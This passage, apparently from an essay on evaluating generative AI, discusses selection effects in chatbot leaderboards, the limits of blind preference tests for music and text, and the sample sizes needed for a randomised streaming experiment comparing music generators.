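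Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite Meta, which tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so 27 of them offer fewer chances of a lucky score than 27 unrelated models would. In the scenarios Yang and Chen examined, the 27 variants were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent attempts. An outsider can't correctly adjust a score for this luck without knowing how many variants the company tested and how similar they were.

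Arena's organisers also sample some models more often than others. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) quotes earlier research showing that closed commercial models appeared in more comparisons than open ones and that the site removed fewer of them. This gave their makers a distribution advantage that the test was meant to exclude. They received more data about what voters like, which can help a company please Arena's voters without making its models more useful elsewhere.

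### The case for market evidence

Most blind tests judge only a short sample, so they leave out much of what makes a product valuable. Ten seconds of a song can't show whether anyone will want to hear it a fifth time. A 100,000-word novel is more than 200 times as long as the excerpts in the fiction study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, who chose short ones partly because the models of the time could not keep a long narrative coherent. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) lists short clips, an emphasis on instrumental music and small samples among the limits of current music tests. It adds that work with music therapists has revealed needs that tests of clips do not capture.

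The judges in blind tests also have little at stake. A Prolific participant earns the same after choosing the worse song, while a listener who adds it to a playlist has to hear it again. The track people prefer in a quick comparison may also not be the one that best serves its purpose. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri asked which track better created the intended mood, and 58.9 percent of answers favoured the human track, although preferences were roughly even. Of the 20 listeners who saw no labels and preferred the upbeat AI track, 13 said the human one was more effective. Repeat use would show a company selling music for relaxation or exercise which tracks are effective, but a preference vote would not.

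Votes on chatbot answers resemble real work even less. Only about 11 percent of the French votes followed a conversation of more than one turn, whereas public models can now finish some tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. *Why machines will still not rule the world* concludes that preference rankings measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, rather than how well models perform long tasks with consequences.

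Voting also hides rare failures. Suppose one in 50 of a chatbot's answers contains a serious mistake. Even if voters notice every mistake, the model's win rate falls by at most two percentage points. A firm that sends 1,000 of its answers to customers each month would send out about 20 serious mistakes, and it might well cancel. Renewals and continued use therefore give evidence about reliability that a vote on one answer does not. They also reflect how well a product fits the way people already work, though that depends partly on the product and the firm rather than the model.

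One comparison suggests that popularity and blind preference can differ even for the same AI songs. *APEX* (2026), a model that predicts how many likes an AI-generated song will get from its sound, ranked songs by predicted likes, and the ranking barely matched listeners' blind choices. It scored 0.518, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is weak evidence of a gap between popularity and preference, because the model may have predicted likes poorly.

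### Randomising exposure in a real market

A streaming service could combine the strengths of both approaches by playing each new song from music generators A and B to the same number of randomly chosen listeners, then counting its streams over the next three months. The songs would also need comparable titles, covers and artist names. Neither generator's songs would then have a famous singer, a better playlist or a larger advertising budget. Some songs would still get lucky and listeners would still copy one another, but luck would not systematically favour either generator. Unlike paid raters, these listeners would be choosing what to play in their own time.

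Because luck varies so much, such a test needs many songs. Suppose that the natural logarithm of a song's streams has a standard deviation of 2.5, so that a song one standard deviation above the median gets about 12 times as many streams as the median song. The service wants to detect a 20 percent difference between the generators' median streams, which is a difference of ln 1.2, or 0.182, on the logarithmic scale. The number of songs it needs from each generator is

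2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2.5² / 0.182² ≈ 2,950

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when the generators are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. A blind test that aims to detect a 55 percent win rate, with the same two safeguards, needs

(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780 comparisons.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) estimates that about 260 direct votes between two chatbots are enough to measure the win rate to within three points. That sample is large enough to identify a chatbot that wins 65 percent of the time, but too small to reliably detect one that wins 55 percent.

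The blind test appears to need less data mainly because it is designed to detect a bigger difference. If generator A's median stream count is 20 percent higher than B's, a random song from A gets more streams than a random song from B only about 52 percent of the time. Detecting a 52 percent win rate in blind pairs would take about 4,900 comparisons. The next table shows how quickly the streaming test becomes easier as the difference grows.

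| Difference in median streams | Chance that a random song from the better generator gets more streams | Songs needed from each generator |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 10,800 |
| 20% | 52% | 2,950 |
| 50% | 55% | 600 |
| 100% | 58% | 200 |

The 780 blind comparisons also need to involve many different songs. If 780 listeners all compare the same two songs, their choices show which song people prefer, but almost nothing about the generators.

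The streaming test's 5,900 songs are easy to supply straight from a generator, since they amount to less than 7 percent of the AI tracks that Deezer receives in a day. Supplying that many songs finished by hand would be impractical, since MEOMURU's second single took about a month. The test can therefore measure what a generator makes unaided, but not what skilled songwriters can do with it.

### Why every song counts

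The calculation assumes the service counts every song, including those that nobody played again. Suppose A and B are equally good, but the company behind A withdraws the worst 6 percent of its songs before the count. The median of the remaining songs is about 20 percent higher than B's, which is the difference the test was designed to detect. Withdrawing the worst half would multiply A's median by more than five, and keeping only the best tenth would multiply it by about 60. This is the same problem as Meta's 27 variants, except that a music company can discard thousands of songs for almost nothing.

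An analyst can introduce the error by accident. Zero has no logarithm, so a spreadsheet may drop songs with no streams without warning. Adding one stream to every song's count before taking logarithms avoids this.

The number of releases can also change how generators rank, even when nobody has hidden anything. *The 2026 World Cup, Anime Edition* (Chowdhury and Chang, 2026) studied 2,021 Instagram posts of anime-style football videos. Among posts that named an AI tool, those naming the video generator Seedance had the most total views, likes and comments, partly because people mentioned it often. Fish Audio had the highest average per video, but it appeared in only eight videos, so one or two posts that happened to do well could explain its lead. Neither figure compares the tools fairly, because the creators chose the tool, the subject and the account.

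Chowdhury and Chang also found that 772 of the 1,548 videos they could check shared material with another video. The second appearance of the same material typically got 29 percent as many daily views per follower as the first. Counting each repost as a new work would therefore lower the average for a tool whose videos people often repost. To prevent both errors, the streaming service would have to register each song before its first play and count later uploads of the same recording as the same song.
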